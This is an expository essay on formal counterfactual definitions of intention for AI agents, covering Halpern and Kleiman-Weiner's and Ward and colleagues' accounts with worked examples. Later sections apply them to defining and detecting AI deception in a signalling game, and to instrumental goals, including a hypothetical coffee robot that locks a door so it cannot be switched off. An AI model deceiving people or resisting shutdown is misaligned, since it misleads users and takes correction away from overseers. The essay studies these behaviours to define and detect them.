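# Defining intention for AI agents: the counterfactual account of Ward and colleagues

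## Intention as a reason for acting, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for it

Intention connects an agent's choice with the outcomes the agent made it for. Philosophers study it as part of the theory of action, and criminal courts use it to tell murder from accident. Researchers in artificial intelligence need it because deception, manipulation and blame are hard to define without mentioning what the agent was trying to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal definition for AI agents, including language models and reinforcement learning systems. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other choice would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the paper's first example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow whatever she did, she would no longer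 want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

A few years before Ward and colleagues' paper, Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist at MIT, gave this idea a precise form in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), while trying to define moral responsibility. Their paper supplied most of the formal tools that the later definition uses.

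### Which intention?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins by distinguishing three uses of the word "intention". Someone writing an encyclopedia entry may intend to finish it by the end of the month, which is an intention for the future. She may be typing with the intention of producing an opening sentence, which is the intention with which she acts. She is also typing intentionally, rather than hitting the keys by accident.

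These can occur separately. A person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and people do idle things intentionally with no further purpose. In a harder case, a man earns money by pumping water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm.

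Ward and colleagues set out to define the intention with which an agent acts, and the pumping case illustrates their rough test for it. If the household were going to die of poison anyway, the man would still pump, because he wants his wages. If he were certain to get his wages whether he pumped or not, he would not pump. He therefore pumps for the money, and the deaths are a side effect. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) explains the same distinction in legal terms. Direct intent covers the results a person aims at, while oblique intent covers side effects that the person knew to be virtually certain. Oblique intent can be enough for a murder conviction in the United Kingdom, so an agent with no direct intent to harm may still be guilty.

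Philosophers disagree about what an intention is. Donald Davidson initially explained the intention with which someone acts in terms of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Michael Bratman treats intentions as plans, which a person keeps and fills in as the time to act approaches. The guarantee test is closer to Davidson's early account because it uses only the agent's beliefs and preferences, which any standard model of a decision already contains.

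Most earlier AI work followed Bratman. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics are formal languages for reasoning about an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions and how they should fit together. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, for instance, Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) store a household robot's intentions in a database, as pairs of an action and a time, and work out how the database should change when new orders or facts come in. Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually treat intention as a primitive and do not combine easily with statistical learning. The objection is serious for a trained neural network, because nobody has written a list of intentions into the network, and rules for keeping such a list consistent do not help identify what would be on it.

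The most influential early BDI paper, by Cohen and Levesque in 1990, is a partial exception because it defines intention in terms of persistent goals. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that its logic cannot represent an agent's utilities or express counterfactual claims. *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, by Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), reported that there was still no agreed logical account of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also describes a formal definition as an open problem, and recalls that a standard textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt "the road to hell".

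### Causal influence models

The counterfactual definitions all rest on causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value based on the values of whatever influences it. Ward and colleagues use structural causal influence models, here shortened to causal influence models. The variables in such a model are chance events, a decision by the agent, and the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. Randomness enters through background factors outside the model.

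Their running example is a video recommender, adapted from work by Evans and Kasirzadeh. A user prefers either comedy or drama, with probability 0.5 each. The recommender has inferred the preference from past sessions and shows a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches the preference or is addictive, and otherwise does not. The recommender's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

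A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does given what it observes. A setting is one complete way the background chance factors can turn out. Together, the policy and setting determine everything that happens. The recommender example has two settings, one where the user prefers comedy and one where the user prefers drama. A policy's value is its utility averaged over the settings. Matching the user's preference yields a utility of 1 in both settings, so its value is 1. Always showing addictive content also has a value of 1. Always showing comedy yields 1 for half the users and 0 for the rest, so its value is 0.5. The helpful policy of matching the user's preference and the manipulative policy of always showing addictive content are therefore both optimal.

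An intervention changes the model from outside. It can force a variable to a value. For example, if the user is forced to watch, every policy is worth 1, even one that always shows comedy. An intervention can also give a variable a new rule. If the user is not tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches their preference, the manipulative policy is worth 0 and the helpful one is still worth 1.

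A model of this sort can describe the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. The agent's beliefs are the natural choice for judging intention, since nobody intends a result that they had no idea would follow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore start from what they call an epistemic state, which consists of a probability for each setting and a utility for each way the variables might turn out. Their agent may even be unsure which causal model is correct. They also assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which lets them work out what it would have done if things had been different.

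### Intending to affect a variable

In the simplest version of the test, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a story about a bomb to show where this version fails.

Louis can plant a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. In one version, Louis gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, loses 200 if he himself goes to jail, and is indifferent to Sibella's death. The paper gives no probability of jail, so suppose it is 10% if he plants the bomb and zero otherwise, and that the bomb is sure to kill both. Planting it then has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would get the full 100 by doing nothing, so he would not plant the bomb. If Sibella were about to die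 anyway, doing nothing would bring him 0, so he would still plant it. The simple test therefore gives the right answer, that he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

Now suppose Louis gains 50 for each death, and planting is still worth 80. If just one of them, Rufus or Sibella, is certain to die anyway, not planting is worth 50, so Louis still plants. By the simple test he therefore intended neither death, which is absurd because he wanted both.

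The way out is to guarantee outcomes in sets. With both deaths certain, not planting is worth 100, and Louis has no reason left to plant anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this into a definition of what it means to *intend to affect* some variables. An agent intends to affect the variables *O* by doing action *a* if there is a set *O′*, containing *O*, that meets two conditions:

- if the variables in *O′* took the values that *a* would have given them, some alternative action would be at least as good as *a*;
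- no smaller set, drawn from the members of *O′*, would already make an alternative at least as good.

In symbols, the first condition is

$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,u(a,e)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in \mathrm{REF}(a)}\;\sum_{e} P(e)\,u\big(a',e \,;\, O'=O'_a(e)\big)$$

where *e* runs over the settings, *P(e)* is the agent's probability for a setting, and *u(a, e)* is the utility of doing *a* in that setting. The term *O′ₐ(e)* stands for the values that the variables in *O′* would have had in setting *e* if the agent had done *a*. REF(*a*) is the reference set, meaning the alternatives with which one compares *a*. The left side is what the agent expects from the action. The right side is what the agent could expect from the best alternative if it came with the action's effects on *O′* thrown in for free.

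The second condition, minimality, excludes side effects. In the first version of the bomb story, guaranteeing both deaths makes doing nothing worth 100, which is more than 80. But guaranteeing Rufus's death alone achieves as much, so the pair is not minimal, and Sibella's death is excluded as a side effect. In the second version, neither death is enough alone, so the pair is minimal, and Louis intends to affect whether each of them dies.

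Ashton restates the minimality condition so that it checks only the smaller sets that still contain *O*. With that wording, the first version of the definition gives the wrong result. To test whether Louis intends Sibella's death, we can add Rufus's death to the set. The pair passes, and the only smaller set left to check is Sibella's death alone, which fails. Louis would then count as intending Sibella's death, even though it means nothing to him. The original condition avoids this because it checks every smaller set, including Rufus's death alone, which passes and so rules out the pair.

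What Louis intends also depends on the risk of jail. At 30%, planting the bomb is worth only 40. If either death were guaranteed without the bomb, he would stay home and get 50, so each death passes the test on its own. Oddly, he then intends to affect each death but not, formally, the two together, because the pair is no longer minimal when one death is enough. Both deaths are needed to pass the test only while the risk is below 25%, and above 50% he has no reason to plant the bomb.

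The test requires a good deal of information about the agent. Ashton notes that the utility function must cover every combination of values, including impossible ones. In his example, a man plants a bomb on his own plane for the insurance, and applying the test requires knowing how much he would value a payout for a plane that never exploded. The search through sets also takes a lot of computation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is harder than NP-complete problems, though it becomes tractable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent, which they think is usually the case.

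The counterfactual approach goes back to *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015). The paper uses influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities that closely resemble causal influence models. It defines an intention as a minimal set of foreseen outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change the agent's best policy. Removing an outcome differs from guaranteeing it, and Ashton finds the instruction to remove a node somewhat ambiguous. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the 2015 definition in terms of fixing nodes and report that it agrees with theirs on the standard examples.

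The 2015 paper also reports an experiment in which one hundred people recruited online read eleven variants of the trolley problem. In each, a man diverts a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. Participants judged whether he had acted in order to kill, whether he had acted in order to save, and whether the act was permissible. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. This is good evidence that people think about intention in roughly this way, but weaker evidence for the 2018 definition, because participants did not see the cases, such as the double murder, that led to the new wording.

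### The choice of reference set

Ashton's other 2021 paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, identifies the reference set as an important difference between the 2015 and 2018 accounts. The 2015 account compared an action with everything else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner dropped this comparison in the 2018 account because of cases like that of Daniel, a philanthropist.

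Daniel values each school and clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Either programme costs him 1 in overhead. He can also do nothing, which costs nothing. He chooses Programme 1, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The table gives the value of his alternatives when some of Programme 1's results are certain to happen anyway.

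| Alternative | No guarantee | 5 schools guaranteed | 4 clinics guaranteed | Both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 2 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make Daniel switch to Programme 2, which would then be worth 9. Guaranteeing the clinics is not enough, since the best alternative would then be worth only 5. The schools therefore form a minimal set by themselves and the clinics belong to no minimal set, so Daniel counts as intending to support only the schools. That seems wrong, because he cares about both equally. If the reference set contains only the option of doing nothing, that option is worth 5 with the schools guaranteed and 4 with the clinics guaranteed, both less than the 8 from the programme he chose. With both guaranteed it is worth 9, so Daniel counts as intending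 to support both schools and clinics.

The verdict on the clinics therefore changes even though nothing about Daniel has. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this freedom to choose the alternatives could look ad hoc, and they offer some guidance. People often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what others expect of them, and a short list of alternatives is easier to compute with. But doing nothing cannot always be the comparison, because an agent who in fact does nothing needs some other alternative. Sometimes a morally better option also belongs on the list.

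They illustrate the moral option with a rescuer who can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of any rescue. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two 8.5, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to affect whether George lives. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends to keep his shoes clean as well, because saving the two men without ruining the shoes would be worth 19, more than saving George.

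We can read intention as an answer to the question "why this rather than that?", where the reference set supplies the "that". The paper's example of two jobs fits this reading well. An agent can choose between two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents, and he takes the first. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her when the alternative is not working, but only to impress her when the alternative is the other job, since he would have earned the money either way.

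The result is the same when we compare policies instead of actions. Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content. If the only alternative in the reference set is always showing comedy, which is worth 0.5, the recommender intends to affect whether the user watches, because guaranteed viewing would raise the alternative's value to 1. If the helpful policy is added to the reference set, the recommender no longer has this intention under the definition. The helpful policy is worth 1 without guaranteed viewing, so the empty set already meets the first condition and no larger set can be minimal. Getting people to watch explains why the recommender avoids constant comedy, but not why it shows addictive content when helpful content would have done equally well. To determine what such a system intends, we must therefore first choose which alternatives to compare it with, and the definition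 does not specify how.

### Intending to bring about an outcome

Saying that an agent intends to affect a variable does not specify which value the agent wants it to have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung because that is the only way to cure the cancer. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the patient's death.

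Their second definition fills the gap. An agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable by doing *a* if

- the agent intends to affect the variable by doing *a*;
- the agent gives that value some chance of occurring under *a*;
- no other value that could occur under *a* has higher expected utility.

For the doctor, both cure and death are possible and cure is better, so the doctor intends to cure the patient even though the patient dies. Ashton counts this in the definition's favour, because the law punishes failed attempts too.

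The requirement that the value be the best possible one is harder to defend. Ashton calls it quite extreme, since the agent may only have wanted a good outcome, and Ward and colleagues find that it can pick out outcomes the agent cannot influence. The value's probability only has to be above zero, provided the action is still worth taking. Lawyers would not object, because an unlikely outcome can be as fully intended as a nearly certain one. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner doubt that this matches ordinary speech. By their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a top prize of $5,000,000 intends to win $5,000,000, and a surgeon whose operation has a 30% chance of complete remission intends to cure the patient. They suggest that "hopes" is the better word in both cases. A person can also hope for less than the best result. The ticket buyer might be happy with any prize over $10,000,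 and the surgeon with a remission of ten years.

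## Ward and colleagues' definition and its use in defining deception

Ward and colleagues keep the guarantee test and the minimality requirement, but apply them to particular outcomes in particular settings. Under this definition, a surgeon can intend a modest remission in the cases where the operation produces one, even though a full cure would be better. The paper develops the definition in three steps.

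### From one outcome to outcomes in settings

The first step, the guarantee test for a single outcome, is enough for the example of Alice and her plants, but not for people who act for several reasons at once. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would persuade her to donate. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter.

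The second step therefore guarantees a set of outcomes together, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, and requires that no smaller set would have been enough. The three benefits belong to such a set, but the newsletter does not, because any set that is enough with it is also enough without it.

The third step deals with chance. A spy sends signals to enemy submarines, hoping to lead them into a minefield that may lie to the east or the west. He intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the minefield is to the east, and west when it is to the west. Sometimes the signal gets lost and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they then sail into the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted, but he did not intentionally cause it, because they would have gone there whatever signal he had sent.

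To separate these cases, Ward and colleagues need a way to guarantee an outcome in some settings and leave it alone in others. They call it a contextual intervention. If *f* is a variable's usual rule, *I* is a new rule and *w* is the chosen set of settings, the variable follows

$$
I_w(\mathrm{pa}, e)=\begin{cases} I(\mathrm{pa}) & \text{if } e\in w\\ f(\mathrm{pa}) & \text{if } e\notin w\end{cases}
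$$

where pa stands for the values of whatever influences the variable, and *e* is the setting. For the spy, we could fix the submarines' course only in settings where the signal arrives.

The full definition, Definition 6 in the paper, compares policies instead of single actions. An agent that follows policy *π* *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables *O* in setting *e* if there are a set of variables *Y* containing *O*, a set of settings for each variable in *Y*, and an alternative policy *π̂* in the reference set, such that

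- *e* is among the chosen settings of every variable in *O*;
- the alternative is at least as good as *π* once it comes with the guarantees:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_\pi|W}\Big]
$$

- no smaller choice of variables or settings would satisfy this inequality.

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy, *π*. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if each variable in *Y* took the value it would have had under *π* in the settings chosen for that variable. *W* is the collection of those settings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's inequality is the special case in which every variable in *Y* is fixed this way in every setting. Ward and colleagues also prove that whenever an agent intends to affect a variable in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, there is at least one setting in which it intentionally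 causes that variable's outcome.

### What the recommender intends

In the earlier example, the recommender's policy of always showing addictive content is worth 1. The table shows what three alternatives would be worth if some users were certain to watch anyway.

| Alternative | No guarantee | Comedy fans watch | Drama fans watch | Everyone watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
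| Always the wrong genre | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always the preferred genre | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Compared with always showing comedy, the recommender intentionally causes the user to watch only in the setting where the user prefers drama. Comedy fans would have watched the comedy anyway, so guaranteeing that they watch adds nothing. Compared with always showing the wrong genre, the recommender intentionally causes the user to watch in both settings, because the alternative reaches 1 only if both groups are certain to watch. Compared with the helpful policy, the recommender intends nothing, as under the older definition.

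Ward and colleagues state that the recommender intentionally causes the user to watch, since any alternative would be just as good if viewing were guaranteed. All three alternatives would be just as good with that guarantee, but the last condition also requires the guarantee to be necessary, and the helpful policy does not need it.

If the reference set contains all three, the result depends on which of two ways we read the last condition. On the first reading, we fix one alternative and look for the smallest guarantee that makes it good enough. The recommender then intends viewing in both settings because of the comparison with the wrong genre, and the helpful policy does not change this. On the second reading, we ask whether a smaller guarantee would make *any* alternative good enough. The helpful policy needs no guarantee, so the recommender intends nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's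 inequality, which uses the best alternative, fits the second reading. The proofs in Ward and colleagues' appendix compare the agent's policy with one alternative at a time, which fits the first.

The first reading would have given a better result for Daniel, the philanthropist. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, and adding the rival programme to the list no longer changes that. Anyone worried about manipulation also has a reason to prefer this reading, because it avoids the awkward result that a system stops intending to capture its users' attention as soon as an equally profitable honest policy becomes available.

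But on this reading, adding alternatives to the reference set can only add intentions, including silly ones. Someone who walks to work along a cliff path could have stepped off the edge. If the set includes that alternative, she counts as walking to work in order to stay alive. So the reference set must still contain only sensible alternatives.

### Two faults in "intends to bring about"

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition selects the best value that a variable could take. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to influence whether the variable takes that value, and that selecting it rules out other outcomes that motivated the agent.

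They show both with a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Suppose this happens 20% of the time whatever the recommender shows, and that the remaining users divide equally between comedy and drama. An awake viewer is worth 1 to the recommender and a sleeping one 2, because the app runs all night. Always showing addictive content is worth 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. The older definition wrongly implies that the recommender intends to bring about viewing by a sleeping user, since that is the best possible value, and that it does not intend to bring about viewing by anyone awake.

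Under the new definition, we compare this policy with always showing the wrong genre, which is worth 0.4 because of the sleepers. Guaranteeing that both groups of awake users watch raises the value of that alternative to 1.2. Guaranteeing that the sleepers watch would add nothing, so we exclude that setting. The recommender therefore intentionally causes the awake users to watch, but not the sleepers.

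An example from Ashton shows why it matters to name outcomes and not just variables. A patient with a brain tumour will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. A robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. Like the doctor in the lung operation, the robot intended to affect whether the patient lived. The guarantee test shows that it intended the patient to survive, not to die. If the patient were certain to survive without surgery, the robot would have no reason to operate, whereas guaranteeing death would give it no reason not to.

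On both accounts, the robot was trying to save the patient, but the accounts differ when there are degrees of success. Suppose surgery has a 10% chance of full recovery, worth 10, and a 30% chance of a few extra years, worth 4, while death is worth 0. Operating is then worth 2.2 and withholding surgery is worth 0. The robot intends only full recovery under the older definition, but under the new one it intends each good result in the settings where surgery produces it, because withholding surgery would also be worth 2.2 only if both results were guaranteed in those settings anyway. This seems right, since the extra years account for more than half of the operation's expected value.

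### Intended outcomes and their causes

The sleeping user illustrates Theorem 7 in the paper: if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Actual causation is Halpern's formal account of what caused a particular event. The decision and the outcome must both have happened, and the outcome would not have happened with a different decision, possibly while we hold some other events fixed. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous.

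The proof mostly follows from minimality. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in the same setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing. We could then remove that setting from the list, so the list would not have been minimal. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome, which the test for causation requires. The paper's proof covers models in which each variable has its own independent source of chance.

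The words "in the agent's own model" matter when an agent accidentally causes an outcome it wanted. In a variant of a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he did not cause it intentionally, because nothing in his own model connected losing control of the car with his uncle's death.

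Corollary 8 also states that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy. This is slightly too strong. Suppose a burglar can either stay at home or break a window while carrying a jammer that silences the alarm. He gets the loot only if the window breaks and the alarm stays silent. The alarm is silent under both policies, so by the corollary he cannot intend its silence.

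Yet the definition gives a different answer. If only the broken window were guaranteed, staying at home would not get him the loot, because without the jammer the alarm would ring. Staying at home would also fail if only silence were guaranteed, because the window would be intact. He needs both outcomes, so the definition counts both as intended, as common sense does. The theorem still holds in this case because we can hold the broken window fixed when we ask what the jammer did. The corollary holds when the outcome in question is the only one we need to guarantee.

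### Deception

Ward, Toni and colleagues had already used this notion of intention in an earlier paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which defined deception for AI systems. The 2024 paper makes intention its main subject and presents its connection with instrumental goals as a key result. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the earlier paper's definition of deception. An agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition if

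- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition and it is false;
- S does not believe it.

Ward and colleagues define belief in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.

Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if it avoids an attack, and 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

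In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. This is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to the signaller. The honest policy is to defend when strong and retreat when weak, which leads the target to attack a weak signaller and is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were certain not to attack a weak signaller, honesty would be worth 3. So a weak signaller defends to prevent an attack. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, which is false, and the signaller does not believe it is strong, because it would defend whatever its type. All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the target.

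A small change to the game shows why the definition of deception requires intention. Suppose a weak signaller also prefers to defend. The target sees the same behaviour and forms the same false belief, and the signaller still benefits from avoiding an attack. But always defending is now worth 3, while retreating when weak is worth 2.7, or 2.9 with a guarantee against attack, so the signaller would rather defend even with the guarantee. It misleads the target as a side effect of doing what it prefers, so it does not deceive. Without the condition on intention, the signaller would count as deceptive in both versions of the game.

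Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use the same definition to classify research on deceptive systems. They value it partly because it does not require the deceiver to lie. They built a game character to mislead players, and it did so overwhelmingly through true statements and selective framing, which a check for false statements would miss. The definition also separates deception from persuasion, in which the persuader acts as though the claim were true.

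Sahbane and colleagues also turned the definition into a program that checks the conditions for deception in every setting of a game, using a known honest policy as the reference. During training, a "shield" rejects any new policy that fails the check. A better policy that passes becomes the new reference. They compared this with a method that removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy, while ordinary training produced the deceptive one.

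In their second game, the signaller could gain only by influencing the target's decision. It usually gained when the target guessed a number correctly, but one time in ten it could gain more by misleading the target. With its influence removed, the signaller had nothing to learn, while the shielded agent learned to report honestly. These are toy games with one step and a few settings. An exhaustive check may be impossible in anything much larger, and the method needs an honest policy to start from.

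### Side effects and the law

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway. Ward and colleagues conclude that Bob intended to get the money and did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

This sounds reasonable for a car, but less so for people. In a case from the Law Commission of England and Wales, the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the plane will die if it explodes. Ashton values the payout at 100 for the owner, going shopping instead at 1, and the deaths at some negative amount *k*. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*. Going shopping with the payout guaranteed is worth 101, so the payout is intended. Going shopping with the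 deaths guaranteed is worth only 1 + *k*, so the deaths are not intended. This holds however little the owner cares about the passengers. The new definition does not change the result, because guaranteeing an unwanted outcome cannot make the alternative more attractive here.

Ashton's response is to leave direct intent as it is and define oblique intent separately. Suppose an agent directly intends some result. It also obliquely intends a side effect if, for a chosen threshold *C*, either

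- the side effect has a probability above *C*, given the action; or
- the side effect has a probability above *C*, given the action and the success of the agent's aim.

The second clause covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But they die in every case where the owner collects the money, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths. Neither clause mentions utility, which makes oblique intent easier to establish once we know the agent intended something. The definition also includes trivial side effects, so the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Ashton excludes results that are the opposite of what the agent directly intends, so the robot surgeon does not obliquely intend the patient's death, which was very likely but which the robot was trying to prevent.

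Ashton also drew up requirements for any definition of intent that courts might apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues list seven and say that their definition meets all but one.

| Requirement | Ward and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Met: the decision is an actual cause in the agent's own model |
| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | Met: any probability above zero will do |
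| Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's own view | Met: the model describes the agent's beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Met: intent depends on the agent's model, not on reality |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | Met |
| Side effects can be obliquely intended | Not met: the definition covers direct intent only |
| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | Met: a policy commits the agent to its later decisions |

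Unlikely outcomes can be intended, but probability can still matter when there are several settings. Suppose a shopkeeper pays 50 for a guard to protect stock worth 100. One of two thieves will come tonight, the first with a probability of 60% and the second with 40%, and the guard would stop either. Hiring the guard is worth 50, and not hiring is worth 0. Suppose also that the stock's safety is the only outcome we may guarantee. Guaranteeing it against the first thief makes not hiring worth 60, which is more than hiring is worth, but guaranteeing it against the second makes not hiring worth only 40. The shopkeeper therefore counts as intending to keep the stock safe only from the likelier thief, although she wants it safe from both.

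The answer about success also depends on how we use the definition. If the robot surgeon's patient dies, the robot does not intentionally cause survival in that setting, because the patient did not survive. It does intend survival in the settings where the operation works, and this is true whichever setting occurs. A court judging a failed attempt would have to ask whether the agent intentionally caused the harm in any setting it thought possible.

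Direct intent matters most for offences where the purpose makes an otherwise ordinary act unlawful. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* gives the example of spoofing, in which a trader misleads the market about supply or demand by placing orders they mean to cancel. Honest traders also cancel orders, so the cancellations alone prove little. A more useful test is whether a trading algorithm would still place a large order if the price were going to move anyway. If not, it placed the order to move the price.

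Some algorithms may not have the beliefs that such a test requires. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers reinforcement learning agents that learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. It starts from the legal scholar Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward can plausibly stand in for wanting. The paper concedes that belief is harder to account for, because the agent has no model of the consequences. Definition 6 faces the same difficulty because it requires the agent's own causal model.

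Even a clear finding of intent would not settle who is responsible. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has always used intent to allocate responsibility, and that courts should attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to score systems on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment and coherence, and to increase human oversight as the score rises. Such a score could help a regulator decide how closely to watch a trading algorithm, but not whether a particular order was meant to deceive.

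## Instrumental goals as intended means

An agent intends many things only because they lead to something else it wants. One of Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent is means-end consistency, which says that an agent that intends a result also intends whatever it must bring about first. For example, someone who intends to empty a safe also intends to open it. Safety researchers call such intermediate results instrumental goals. Some of them, such as staying switched on, help with almost any final goal, so an agent might pursue them even if nobody asked it to.

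Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. It must get beans, run the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot and each step subtracts 1, so the full plan is worth 7. The table shows the value of two alternatives.

| Alternative | No guarantee | Beans guaranteed | All three steps guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
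| Skip only the beans | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the beans were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, still get its coffee and save itself the effort, so it intends to get the beans. The same goes for the other two steps. If the alternative is doing nothing, guaranteeing one or two steps is not enough, because coffee needs all three. Guaranteeing all three makes doing nothing worth 10, so they form a minimal set and the robot again intends each of them.

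The robot resists being switched off so that it can get the coffee, even if it places no value on its own survival. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will come to switch it off, and it can prevent this by locking the kitchen door beforehand, which lowers the plan's value by 1. Without the lock, the risk of being switched off reduces the plan's value from 8 to 6. With the lock, the plan is worth 7. If the robot were certain to stay on even when someone came, it would do better to leave the door unlocked, since the plan would then be worth 8. It therefore intends to stay on in the settings where someone comes, but not in the others, where it would have stayed on anyway. If the chance of someone coming were below 10%, the robot would leave the door unlocked.

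The comparison with doing nothing works only because each step is a separate condition for coffee. Suppose the machine cannot run without beans, and coffee follows whenever the machine runs and the robot stays on. Guaranteeing both conditions would then bring an idle robot its coffee, so the beans belong to no minimal set. The robot does not intend to get the beans when its plan is compared with doing nothing, although it cannot make coffee without them. It does intend to get them when its plan is compared with one that skips only the beans. Means-end consistency, which Ward and colleagues say their definition satisfies, therefore holds here only if the reference set includes a plan that leaves out the step in question.

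### Control incentives

Tom Everitt and several co-authors had already formalised instrumental goals in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Earlier work asked only whether an agent would gain from controlling a variable. That is too broad, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, because a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way of doing so. An *instrumental control incentive* covers only what the agent's decision can influence. There is such an incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy *π\**, there are an observation *o* that the agent might make and a decision *d* such that

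$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\mid o\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\mid o\big]
$$

Here *U* is the agent's total utility, and *X_d* is the value *X* would have had if the agent had chosen *d*. The left side is the expected utility when *X* behaves as though the agent had chosen *d* and everything else follows the optimal policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through *X*, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, there is an incentive on *X*.

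If we take away the coffee robot's beans but keep all its work, it loses 3 utility for the work and gets no coffee. Its total utility is then −3 instead of 7, so there is a control incentive on the beans. The guarantee test instead keeps the beans and takes away the work.

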